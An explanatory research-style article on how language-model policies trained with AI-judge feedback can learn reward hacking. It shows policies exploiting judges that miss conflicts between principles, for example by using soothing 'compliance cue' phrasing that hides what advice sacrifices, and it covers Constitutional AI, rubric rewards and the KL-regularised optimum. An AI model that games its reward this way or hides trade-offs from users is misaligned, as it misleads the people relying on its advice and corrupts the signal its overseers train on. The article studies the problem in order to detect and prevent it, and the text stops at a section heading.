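# How policies trained on AI feedback learn to exploit judges that miss conflicts between principles

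## What does it mean for an AI judge to miss a conflict between principles?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, called the *policy*, using a second AI model, called the *judge*, to evaluate its answers. Developers give the judge written principles, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", and turn its verdicts into the reward that training maximises. The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare answers. RLAIF's main attraction is scale. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes that AI models produce far more feedback than human annotators, at lower cost.

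Written principles sometimes favour different answers to the same question. Someone who asks for advice in such a case often needs to know which consideration is being sacrificed and what is lost as a result. A judge that misses the conflict may give much the same score whether an answer admits this loss or hides it. If so, the reward doesn't train the policy to admit the loss, and the policy can learn to replace the admission with anything else that raises the score, such as a soothing phrase.

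### The training loop

An early and influential version came from Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. After a preliminary round of ordinary fine-tuning, their reinforcement learning stage ran like this:

1. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and a principle worded as a question, such as which answer is less harmful. The developers record how much probability the judge puts on each option.
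3. The developers fit a *preference model* to a large number of these judgments. A preference model reads one answer and returns one number, higher for the sort of answer the judge tended to pick.
4. The policy writes fresh answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This step repeats many times.

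Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Some later systems drop the preference model and use the judge's verdict directly as the policy's reward.

A common current form of the judge's task is *rubric scoring*. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights, which the judge checks one at a time. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

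$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ is the judge's score on it and $w_k$ is its weight. On their account a constitution and a rubric are the same kind of object at different levels of detail: the constitution lists what matters in general, and the rubric lists what matters for this prompt. *Autorubric* (2026) gives an idea of the size of these lists. Its reinforcement learning demonstration used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria written by experts, and the average rubric score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

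Whichever form the score takes, it is a *proxy reward*, the number that training maximises in place of the quality it is meant to measure. *Reward hacking* means raising that number without improving the quality, or while making it worse.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, supply the most useful definitions here. Take two candidate answers to a prompt and put them to each principle separately. Each principle returns 1 if it favours one answer, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it has no preference. There are then three possibilities:

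- *Consensus*: at least one principle has a preference, and no two principles disagree.
- *Conflict*: at least two principles favour opposite answers, so that the product of their values is −1.
- *Indifference*: every principle returns 0.

In one example from Buyl and colleagues, the two answers are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". The principle of being helpful favours the first and the principle of referring people to experts favours the second, so somebody has to decide which principle takes priority. Buyl and colleagues call the latitude in that decision *alignment discretion*. They found such conflicts in 15 to 20 percent of the answer pairs in two safety datasets. They also point out that a preference for one answer doesn't show how the decision was made. A training set of such preferences therefore contains the outcome of each conflict but no record that the principles conflicted.

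These definitions apply to conflicts over a pair of answers, but the conflicts that matter to a user are in the situation itself. The two do not always match, as the following constructed example shows.

### The father and the car keys

A woman writes that her father has early dementia and still drives. He has had two near misses and refuses to give up driving, so she asks how to stop him. Two principles apply to her question, protecting people from serious harm and respecting a person's right to run his own life. She gets one of three answers.

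Answer A recommends taking the keys. It explains that this overrides her father's wishes and that he will lose independence he values, but that the danger to him and to others justifies the loss.

Answer B also recommends taking the keys. It says the plan "honours his autonomy while keeping everyone safe" and mentions no downside.

Answer C opens with a stock sentence about the difficult balance between safety and independence. It then recommends taking the keys without mentioning the balance again, so she does not learn which of the two it sacrifices or what her father would lose as a result.

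Only answer A contains a *stated cost*, which names the principle that gives way and what is lost as a result. B and C each contain an *omitted trade-off*, because they settle a conflict without a stated cost where the user needed one. B's phrase about honouring autonomy is a *compliance cue*, wording that signals adherence to a principle whether or not the advice adheres to it. C's opening sentence is also a compliance cue, but it is harder to catch because it names the conflict.

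Safety and autonomy conflict over whether to take the keys or let the father go on driving, because safety favours the first and autonomy the second. They don't conflict over A and B, which give the same advice. Safety favours neither answer, and strictly autonomy shouldn't either, since the father loses the keys in both. But if the judge takes B's phrase at face value, autonomy favours B, no principle opposes it, and the pair becomes a consensus for the answer that hides what the father loses. A principle of candour would favour A, provided the list contains one and the judge applies it to this kind of silence. Buyl and colleagues define their categories with a perfect evaluator for each principle in mind, but they acknowledge that real principles are often too vague for that, and in practice they used GPT-4o.

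The same thing can happen with a rubric. Suppose an invented rubric awards four points for protecting others on the road, three for respecting the father's autonomy, two for practical steps and one for a kind tone. A judge that accepts B's claims uncritically gives it all ten points. The same judge may deny A the three autonomy points because A admits to overriding the father's wishes. A would then score seven, even though it is the honest answer and B leaves the father no better off than A does.

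Let $J(x,y)$ be the judge's score, and consider many pairs like A and B that match in advice, length and tone, except that A states the cost and B doesn't. A judge is *conflict-insensitive* if the gap $J(x,A)-J(x,B)$ stays close to zero across those pairs. If the gap is reliably negative, the judge is worse than insensitive because it rewards concealment. Replacing B with C is a separate test, because a judge might distinguish A from B merely by detecting the word "balance".

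A small defect of this kind matters more in a judge than in a single tired rater. Srivastava and Aggarwal model human errors as random noise, which shrinks as labels accumulate. They model a judge's errors as a bias that depends on the answer, so more data doesn't remove it. This understates the problem with human raters, who also share many biases. But the model seems right about judges, because a judge that overlooks the downside in the daughter's case will probably overlook it in similar cases.

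### Three ways to miss the conflict

A judge that gives A and B the same score may have arrived there by quite different routes, and each needs a different repair.

An AI judge may miss a conflict between two principles because it never saw both. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. All 16 concerned harmlessness, and helpfulness came in through separate human comparisons, so the AI judge never had to weigh a helpfulness principle against a harmlessness one. The preference model then combined the human and AI comparisons. That can produce a sensible balance, but nobody asked the judge the question that the daughter faces.

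*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested what happens when a system revises its answers using feedback from a judge that lacks the material the answers must respect. On instruction following and question answering, the revised answers were worse than the originals. On instruction following, the loss grew with every round, and it persisted when the judge was shown the user's request but not the constraints. The study tried three judges, with prices that differed by a factor of 10 to 17, and swapping one for another made less difference than changing the material the judge could see. This is limited evidence about trained policies, because revising an answer is not reinforcement learning, and a constraint in an instruction-following test is very different from a father's autonomy.

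A judge may also miss a conflict when both principles are in its prompt, because these models have trouble noticing that a response has left out a trade-off. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was the removal of a fact's main statement in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. Across eight judge designs, the rate at which the judge scored the flawed note below the clean one was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. They explain that an omission leaves no text for the judge to point at. Extending this result to ethical advice is an inference, and omissions there may well be harder to catch, since a consultation transcript at least contains the missing fact, while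 the daughter's message doesn't mention what her father stands to lose.

The last possibility is that the judge detects the conflict but doesn't change its score. This can easily happen by accident, because a judge's reasoning affects training only through the final score. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a judge reason about moral arguments along 15 dimensions of quality. The judge then output four preferences, but only the overall preference served as the reward. Anything such a judge writes about a neglected duty has no effect on training unless it changes the overall preference.

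With rubrics, the cause is often simply that no criterion asks an answer to state what it gives up by favouring one principle, so doing so earns no points. Even when a criterion does ask for this, other points can outweigh it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, observe that when a rubric reward adds up points, different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward. An answer that omits what it gives up but gains a point or two for structure and tone can tie with one that does the reverse. Developers can at least change the weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turned a general constitution into weighted rubric items, and reweighting single items changed the targeted behaviour predictably, in experiments that included trade-offs between safety and helpfulness.

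One can tell the three apart by changing what the judge is asked. The first test is to put both principles in its prompt and see whether its scores for A and B move apart. If they don't, the next is to ask it to list what each answer sacrifices. A judge that lists the sacrifices correctly but still gives the same two scores has a weighting problem, and making it better at noticing conflicts won't fix that.

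### When silence is fine

An answer doesn't need to list every tradeoff it makes, because principles constantly conflict in small ways. For example, a user who asks for a short and thorough summary has asked for two things that compete. A good writer just picks a length, and adding a paragraph on the tension between brevity and completeness would make the answer worse. Fox and colleagues similarly allow a concise clinical note to leave out facts from the consultation.

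A reasonable test is whether knowing the downside could change what the user does. If the daughter understands that the plan takes something from her father, she might first try a formal driving assessment, arrange lifts before taking the keys, or at least not tell him that it is all for his independence. If he is walking to the car right now, the answer should focus on the keys, and the rest can wait.

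People and models will draw this line in different places, which makes omitted trade-offs hard to count. Fox and colleagues had this problem with medical facts. When two frontier models graded how much the same details mattered, they agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.662 with a written grading rubric, but that measurement also used a different pair of models and a different set of items. There is no obvious reason to expect moral costs to be easier to grade than medical facts.

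Because an answer may leave a conflict unmentioned, rewarding every mention of one, which is the simplest fix, also won't work. A judge that did this would reward answer C, as well as many pointless caveats in answers about summaries.

### What has been tested directly

No published experiment appears to have directly tested the claim that judges that miss conflicts between principles produce policies that hide trade-offs, so the claim rests on related experiments and on reasoning about how training works. To test it directly, researchers would measure how much a judge's score responds to a hidden conflict, train one policy on that judge and another on a judge that differs only in this respect, and then count the trade-offs each policy omits when answering new questions.

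The closest study is by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They extracted moral dilemmas from four classic books and used a logic solver to check that, in the encoded version of each dilemma, either duty could be fulfilled alone but no action fulfilled both. This left 156 dilemmas. A small Gemma-4 model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged them itself, comparing every pair in both orders for quality of argument. Over training, "must" and "should" became much more frequent, while concessive words such as "though" and "even if" became less frequent. On a separate set of everyday advice posts, the share of replies that the trained model itself classed as indirect fell from 25.5 to 6.2 percent. A larger judge that took no part in training also found a drop of 10.6 percentage points.

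That looks much like a policy learning to stop stating the drawbacks of its answers, but there are several reasons for caution. The researchers checked their judge against human ratings of argument quality and never measured its response to a hidden conflict. They had instructed the policy to argue each case from one assigned ethical framework, so some one-sidedness was expected. The policy may have used fewer concessive words while still stating as many drawbacks, and directness can be an improvement. On deliberately ambiguous scenarios, the policy recognised the ambiguity slightly more often than before, in 19.1 percent of cases, up from 16.0 percent. The judge also shared the policy's weights throughout, so the results don't show whether a separate, fixed judge would have had the same effect.

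Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, come closer to showing causation, though their subject is further from conflicts between principles. They trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. One judge, set to be strict, rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states such as the Roman Empire. The model trained on its verdicts then answered "I don't know" to 98 percent of new questions about such capitals, although it had known them all before training. To show that those verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the rejections of a judge at a more lenient setting and edited only the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. The refusal rate after training was 5 percent with all twelve accepted and 90 percent with all twelve rejected.

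So a measured blind spot in a judge can become general behaviour in the policy, and a dozen verdicts among 750 training questions can be enough. In that case, however, the behaviour came from a penalty, because the judge marked right answers wrong. A judge that cannot tell A from B penalises neither. A smaller result from the same work, on the form of answers, may be more relevant to hidden trade-offs. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. A phrase like "honours his autonomy" is also a matter of form, and it fits almost any question about an ageing parent.

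*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes hacking patterns that other researchers had published and shows which of them a policy exploits when trained against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges before training. The same design would suit hidden conflicts. Researchers could build the matched pairs, measure the gap for several judges, and check whether the policies trained on the judges with the smallest gaps drift towards answer B.

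## How do AI feedback systems come to overlook conflicts?

Much of what a judge misses is due to how developers collect and combine its verdicts. The simplest case is Constitutional AI, in which Bai and colleagues showed the judge one principle, drawn at random from 16, for each comparison. The same arithmetic applies to any system that turns several principles into one number, even though developers have changed their methods a great deal since 2022.

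### What an average label hides

Suppose that ten of the 16 principles favour the first of two answers, six favour the second, and the judge is certain every time. The label is 1 when the draw lands on one of the ten and 0 when it lands on one of the six. Over many similar pairs, the average label is

$$\frac{10}{16}\times 1+\frac{6}{16}\times 0=0.625$$

Suppose instead that all 16 principles favour the first answer only slightly, so the judge gives that answer a probability of 62.5 percent whichever principle it is shown. The average label is again 0.625.

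The preference model can't distinguish these two situations. Under the usual formula, the probability that it prefers the first answer is $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Training pushes that probability towards the average label, which is 0.625 in both situations, so the gap between the scores ends up at $\ln(0.625/0.375)$, or about 0.51. The policy is therefore trained on a mild preference even when the principles sharply disagree.

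In the first situation the individual labels are ones and zeros, while in the second they are all 0.625. A developer who had the judge compare the same pair 16 times, once under each principle, would see the split. But Bai and colleagues generated only one comparison for each prompt, so the judge never evaluated the same pair under a second principle.

It is unclear how often their 16 principles split like this. They describe many of them as quite similar, so a ten-to-six split was probably rare. The most likely clash was between principles for choosing the least harmful answer and principles they had reworded to steer the judge away from over-reactive or accusatory answers. Drawing principles at random also made the preference model more robust than using one principle for every label. Anthropic's later public account of Claude's constitution describes the same practice. As Buyl and colleagues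 quote it, the model "does not look at every principle every time", though each one is used often over the course of training.

Letting the judge reason before it answers doesn't necessarily help. When Bai and colleagues tried this, the written reasoning usually committed the judge to one answer, so its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Clamping every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better. But a verdict reached after weighing two principles at length then gets the same 0.6 as one reached without hesitation. With clamped labels, the ten-to-six split averages 0.525 and a unanimous, certain verdict averages 0.6, a difference that a small change in the judge's confidence could also produce.

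The same work measured a case in which one score hid a trade-off, although that score was based on human labels rather than AI labels. Bai and colleagues had a model revise its answers to hostile prompts several times and scored each round with three preference models, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one trained on both kinds of comparison. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision while the helpfulness score fell, so the combined score alone showed only steady improvement.

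Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that the judgment that settles a conflict can come from the annotators' instructions, a tie-breaking rule, the way developers combine labels, or a later stage of training. In Constitutional AI, the ethical decision of how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness presumably depended in part on how many comparisons of each kind were in the training data.

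### Whose priorities end up in the policy?

Buyl and colleagues worked out how people and models rank principles in practice by analyzing thousands of labels together, since a single label can't show which principle took priority. They used the test sets of two public human preference datasets, Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Neither dataset comes with a full list of guiding principles, so they had GPT-4o apply 21 principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier project on writing a constitution with public input.

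Their first measurement, *arbitrariness*, is how often an annotator picks the worse answer when the principles agree on which one is better. The second concerns the pairs in which principles conflict. For every two principles $c$ and $c'$, they counted how often the annotator sided with each, then fitted a weight $w$ to every principle so that

$$\Pr(c \text{ wins against } c')\approx\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})$$

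Sorting the principles by weight gives an annotator's priorities. The distance between two annotators is the share of principle pairs that they rank in opposite orders, so identical rankings have a distance of 0 percent, reversed rankings 100 percent, and unrelated rankings about 50 percent.

The table shows the main results in percent. "Reward model" is another name for a preference model. Each arrow points from a policy's figure before reinforcement learning to its figure afterwards.

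| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Distance from human priorities, HH-RLHF | Distance from human priorities, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (overall preference) | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward models trained by Buyl and colleagues | 21.8–22.9 | 13.1–13.6 | 14.3–20.5 | 15.9–16.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.1 → 67.3 | 48.2 → 50.3 | 69.0 → 71.2 | 51.3 → 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.0 → 9.1 | 58.7 → 60.1 | 39.1 → 43.9 | 42.3 → 48.2 |
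| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |

People went against the principles surprisingly often, and the reward models trained on their choices did so nearly as often. GPT-4o very rarely did, but this is very weak evidence that it follows the principles, because GPT-4o also judged what the principles favoured.

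When principles conflicted in HH-RLHF, the human annotators sided most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They sided least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense in a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle won every time. The reward models reproduced this ranking fairly well, but the policies trained against them did not. The policies' priorities started far from the annotators' and stayed far from them, with every change in distance smaller than the standard errors.

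These figures suggest that a policy doesn't simply inherit its judge's priorities, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Buyl and colleagues asked each trained policy which of two ready-made answers was better, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts what a policy writes. A model could start writing differently and still compare other answers as before. Razeghi makes this point about fixed pairs in general, which leave out the model's own answers and so can't show how often those answers favour one principle over another.

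The Llama figures are also suspect. Llama-3 8B went against the principles about two-thirds of the time on HH-RLHF, while random choice would do so half the time. A model this small may have had trouble with the comparison task, in which case its ranking of 21 principles is mostly noise.

The result is still a useful warning, because a policy can learn what its judge rewards without adopting the judge's priorities. For example, a policy could learn to tell the daughter who asks how to stop her father driving that the plan "honours his autonomy". It could learn this from a judge that weights autonomy heavily or from one that barely weights it, as long as the judge takes the phrase at face value. Comparing the priorities of judge and policy therefore can't show whether the policy hides trade-offs.

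PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer, so it records a conflict between helpfulness and safety whenever the two labels favor different answers. Buyl and colleagues lost this information by training their reward models only on the overall preference. The principles people appear to prioritize also depend on which question they are asked. The ranking inferred from the safety labels reversed 32.1 percent of the principle pairs in the overall ranking, and the one inferred from the helpfulness labels reversed 25.6 percent. Asking people a different question therefore changed their apparent priorities at least as much as replacing them with GPT-4o did.

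### Rules that nobody wrote

Rewriting the list of principles doesn't eliminate conflicts. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would cover more cases but probably create more conflicts. They expect more specific principles to conflict less but leave more cases uncovered. The judge still has to settle the remaining conflicts, and a plain list contains no instructions for doing so.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the judge contributes to a verdict beyond the principles it is given. They had language models infer principles that would explain the choices in three datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. They then kept each list of up to 30 principles fixed and changed only how the list was used to reach a verdict. In one version, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer.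 In another, the model voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. Across 18 combinations of dataset and model, the two methods agreed on 73.4 percent of new pairs, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing.

A third method let the single most reliable applicable principle decide. It agreed with the majority vote 83.4 percent of the time but with the language model judge only 71.0 percent of the time. The two mechanical rules resemble each other more than either resembles the judge, which suggests that the judge was deciding in some other way. The judge matched the original human choices slightly more often than the majority vote did, in 64.5 percent of pairs compared with 60.7 percent.

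The 73 percent figure combines conflicts between principles with cases where the judge has to decide what to do because a principle is vague or none really fits. When Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote marginal ones, agreement rose to 78.4 percent and the judge's advantage over the majority vote shrank to about one point. Better drafting therefore takes away some of the judge's discretion, though the two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

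The judge's unwritten rules also depend on which model is judging. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only 72 percent of the time. When the same model judged twice, it gave the same answer both times in about 80 percent of cases, so random variation explains much of the disagreement between models, but not all of it.

Clifford and colleagues prove that writing the missing rules as a series of if-then steps quickly becomes unmanageable if principles are to outvote one another. For an odd number $d$ of principles, a decision tree that always reproduces the majority needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints, whereas a strict order of priority needs only $2d+1$. With 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints against 59. A rulebook short enough to read will therefore tend to rank one principle above another, even where several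 weaker considerations together ought to outweigh a stronger one.

Companies write much longer documents than a list of 16 or 21 principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, combines broad principles with specific rules and worked examples. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well the version then in force handled conflicts. They chose it because it was the only detailed specification publicly available at the time.

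A catalogue of 3,307 values that researchers had found in real conversations with Claude supplied 150,000 random pairs. Three language models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, plus versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. More than 410,000 requests remained after filtering.

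Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible responses, ranging from strongly opposed to a given value (0) to strongly in favour of it (6), and then matched each model's answer to one of them. The spread of these scores measured the models' disagreement. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the whole Model Spec and checked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it.

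In 9.7 percent of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, a majority of evaluators rated all five answers either non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 0.7 percent of the scenarios where the models disagreed least. If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may not permit any answer, and Zhang and colleagues found contradictions when they read such cases. Some requests carried risks that the Model Spec didn't list but could also have come from legitimate researchers. Helping broke the Model Spec's safety principles, and refusing broke its instruction to assume good intentions.

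The evaluators often disagreed with one another too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of answers, compared with about 52 percent expected by chance given how often each one objected. Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. If one evaluator's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five answers fail rises from 9.7 to 49.4 percent. Choosing one of these models as a judge would therefore greatly affect how the document is interpreted, and the person choosing would probably not notice.

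For hidden trade-offs, cases where every answer passes are more worrying than cases where every answer fails. All five answers passed in 17.9 percent of the scenarios on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed. In one scenario, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the models rightly refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused, yet all of them complied equally well. A pass-or-fail reward based on these verdicts would not train a policy to favour the better answer.

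Another case closely resembles an omitted trade-off. A parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. An OpenAI model supplied one. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established science broke the requirement of factual accuracy. o3 passed the answer because everything in it was true. It also credited the answer with pointing out a possible problem because the answer mentioned the value of a "well-rounded education".

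That phrase looks very much like a compliance cue. It hints at what the children would miss without warning the parent that the gaps might hurt the children at college. Zhang and colleagues print only a shortened version of the answer, so the full version may have included a plainer warning, and one example can't show how common this is. But o3 was a leading model in 2025 and was given the whole specification.

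### Naming what matters and weighing it

All of this would be less serious if capable models reliably spotted what was at stake in a dilemma, and there is good evidence that they often do. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had asked models to analyse the dilemmas and found that they missed many of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the lists themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary analyses of those dilemmas scored 68 to 72 percent.

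This suggests that models can identify considerations they leave out of their answers, so an omitted trade-off may not come from ignorance. A judge might detect far more if developers asked it for a list before asking for a score. The effect may be smaller than it appears, however. Mistral 7B v0.1, a much smaller and older model, captured 85.7 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test is probably quite easy to pass with a long, generic list.

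Zhu and Lazar also argue that ordinary analyses scored low in large part because the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. They had GPT-5.4 identify criteria that were too specific and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the rewrites. Rewording 44 percent of the criteria raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 percent. Both models were among the 13, which could have biased the rewording in their favor, but the gains were similar for all 13.

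When Zhu and Lazar matched criteria written by philosophers with similar ones written by models, the philosophers' versions typically demanded something extra. Some required an answer to name a consideration and also explain how it affected the overall reasoning. That requirement may be fussy in a general test of moral knowledge, but it is central when a question contains a hidden trade-off. An answer that explains how taking the keys would affect the father's independence helps his daughter much more than one that only mentions his independence.

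The models' criteria also included requirements like these. Among the criteria that appeared on only one side, 816 written by models required an answer to connect its reasoning to its conclusion, compared with 102 written by philosophers. Another 597 written by models required a balanced framing of the dilemma, compared with 103 written by philosophers. Those are less reassuring, because an answer could meet some of them with a stock sentence about a difficult balance.

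Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can both identify and weigh conflicting considerations, which seems to go further than their method allows. MoReBench checks each criterion separately, so an answer can do well without making clear which consideration prevails and why. They do limit the claim to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model that writes good criteria might still fail in messier situations where it has to work out for itself what matters.

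In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models weigh one kind of wrong against another. If a model does, its choices should at least fit some ranking. No ranking fits a model that judges betrayal worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than cruelty, and cruelty worse than betrayal. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven principles, and asked which was worse. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models.

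In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of wrongs in the weak sense that the model always gave the higher-ranked one a probability of at least 50 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, only 8 sets did, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also considered whether a model might draw on several rankings, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

Getting 36 consistent rankings out of 60 is far better than chance, although the paper presents it as a poor result. There are 5,040 ways to rank seven principles and 2,097,152 ways to settle the 21 pairs, so a model that settled each pair at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in 416 sets. Something was clearly guiding the choices, but it may not have been anything moral, since a ranking based on how shocking the sentences sound would be just as consistent.

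The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or changed where the choices failed to fit a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm dropped from the worst kind of wrong to the second least bad. People also show order effects in moral judgments, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models are worse. They had to run every model without its reasoning mode because they read each choice from the probabilities of the first word, and models that reason first may well be more consistent. The study left out Claude because it doesn't make those probabilities available.

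Averaging almost entirely hid the inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking. These four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm always worst and disloyalty always least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. This is a reason for caution about the priorities Buyl and colleagues inferred, which also come from pooling choices across a whole dataset. A preference model does something similar when it learns from a judge's labels, so it could learn to reward answers according to a consistent moral ranking that the judge never followed in any one set of choices.

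Models are good at listing moral considerations when asked, but less dependable when they have to pick one option straight away. The original form of AI feedback relied on such immediate choices. When Bai and colleagues left out the reasoning step, they took their judge's verdict from the probabilities of "A" and "B", much as Wasson and colleagues did with "1" and "2". Such a judge might be able to list what the father stands to lose and still give a verdict that depends on which answer came first.

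## How does training turn a judge's insensitivity into the policy's behaviour?

Training makes an answer more common only if it scores higher than the alternatives. A judge that can't distinguish an honest answer from an evasive one therefore doesn't automatically produce an evasive policy, because a truly indifferent judge gives both answers the same score. The quantity that training maximises determines how large a difference in score must be to affect the policy.

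### From scores to odds

In its textbook form, training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting policy's probability of writing answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new probability and $r(y)$ the score. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

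$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one attaches a multiplier $\lambda$ to that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

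Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this distribution is the only maximiser. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The constant of proportionality cancels when one answer is compared with another:

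$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}\times e^{(r(B)-r(A))/\beta}$$

In the example of the daughter who wants to stop her father driving, answer A says that taking the keys overrides his wishes, and answer B says that it "honours his autonomy". Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting policy writes one answer like B for every three like A. If both score the same, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3. If B scores 0.2 higher, the odds are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and rise to about 2.5 to 1. If the policy writes only these two kinds of answer, B's share rises from 25 to 71 percent.

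B becomes as common as A when its score leads A's by $0.1\times\ln 3$, or about 0.11. That is slightly more than one point on the invented ten-point rubric for this question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. B led by three points on that rubric, which would take the odds to nearly 7 to 1 in B's favour.

A judge that is indifferent between A and B therefore teaches the policy neither candour nor omission. The policy learns omission only if something also tilts the score towards B. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about image generators, uses the same ratio to argue that reward hacking occurs only when the proxy reward ranks two samples in the wrong order.

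A and B each stand for many wordings, and training favours a class of answers according to its average value of exp(score/β), which gives high scores extra weight. If β is 0.1, every answer like A scores 0.8, and half of those like B score 0.7 and half 0.9, the average scores are equal but the odds of B relative to A still rise by a factor of 1.54. A judge that reacts unevenly to compliance cues could therefore push the policy towards B, even if the cues don't raise the average score.

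Some systems leave out the KL penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did so by default because they had not seen it improve results. With $\beta$ at zero, even a tiny lead for B raises its odds without limit, and in practice the shift stops only when training ends. If there is an exact tie, nothing pulls the policy back to its starting odds, so chance could move them either way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to settle on one outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

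### What could tilt the score

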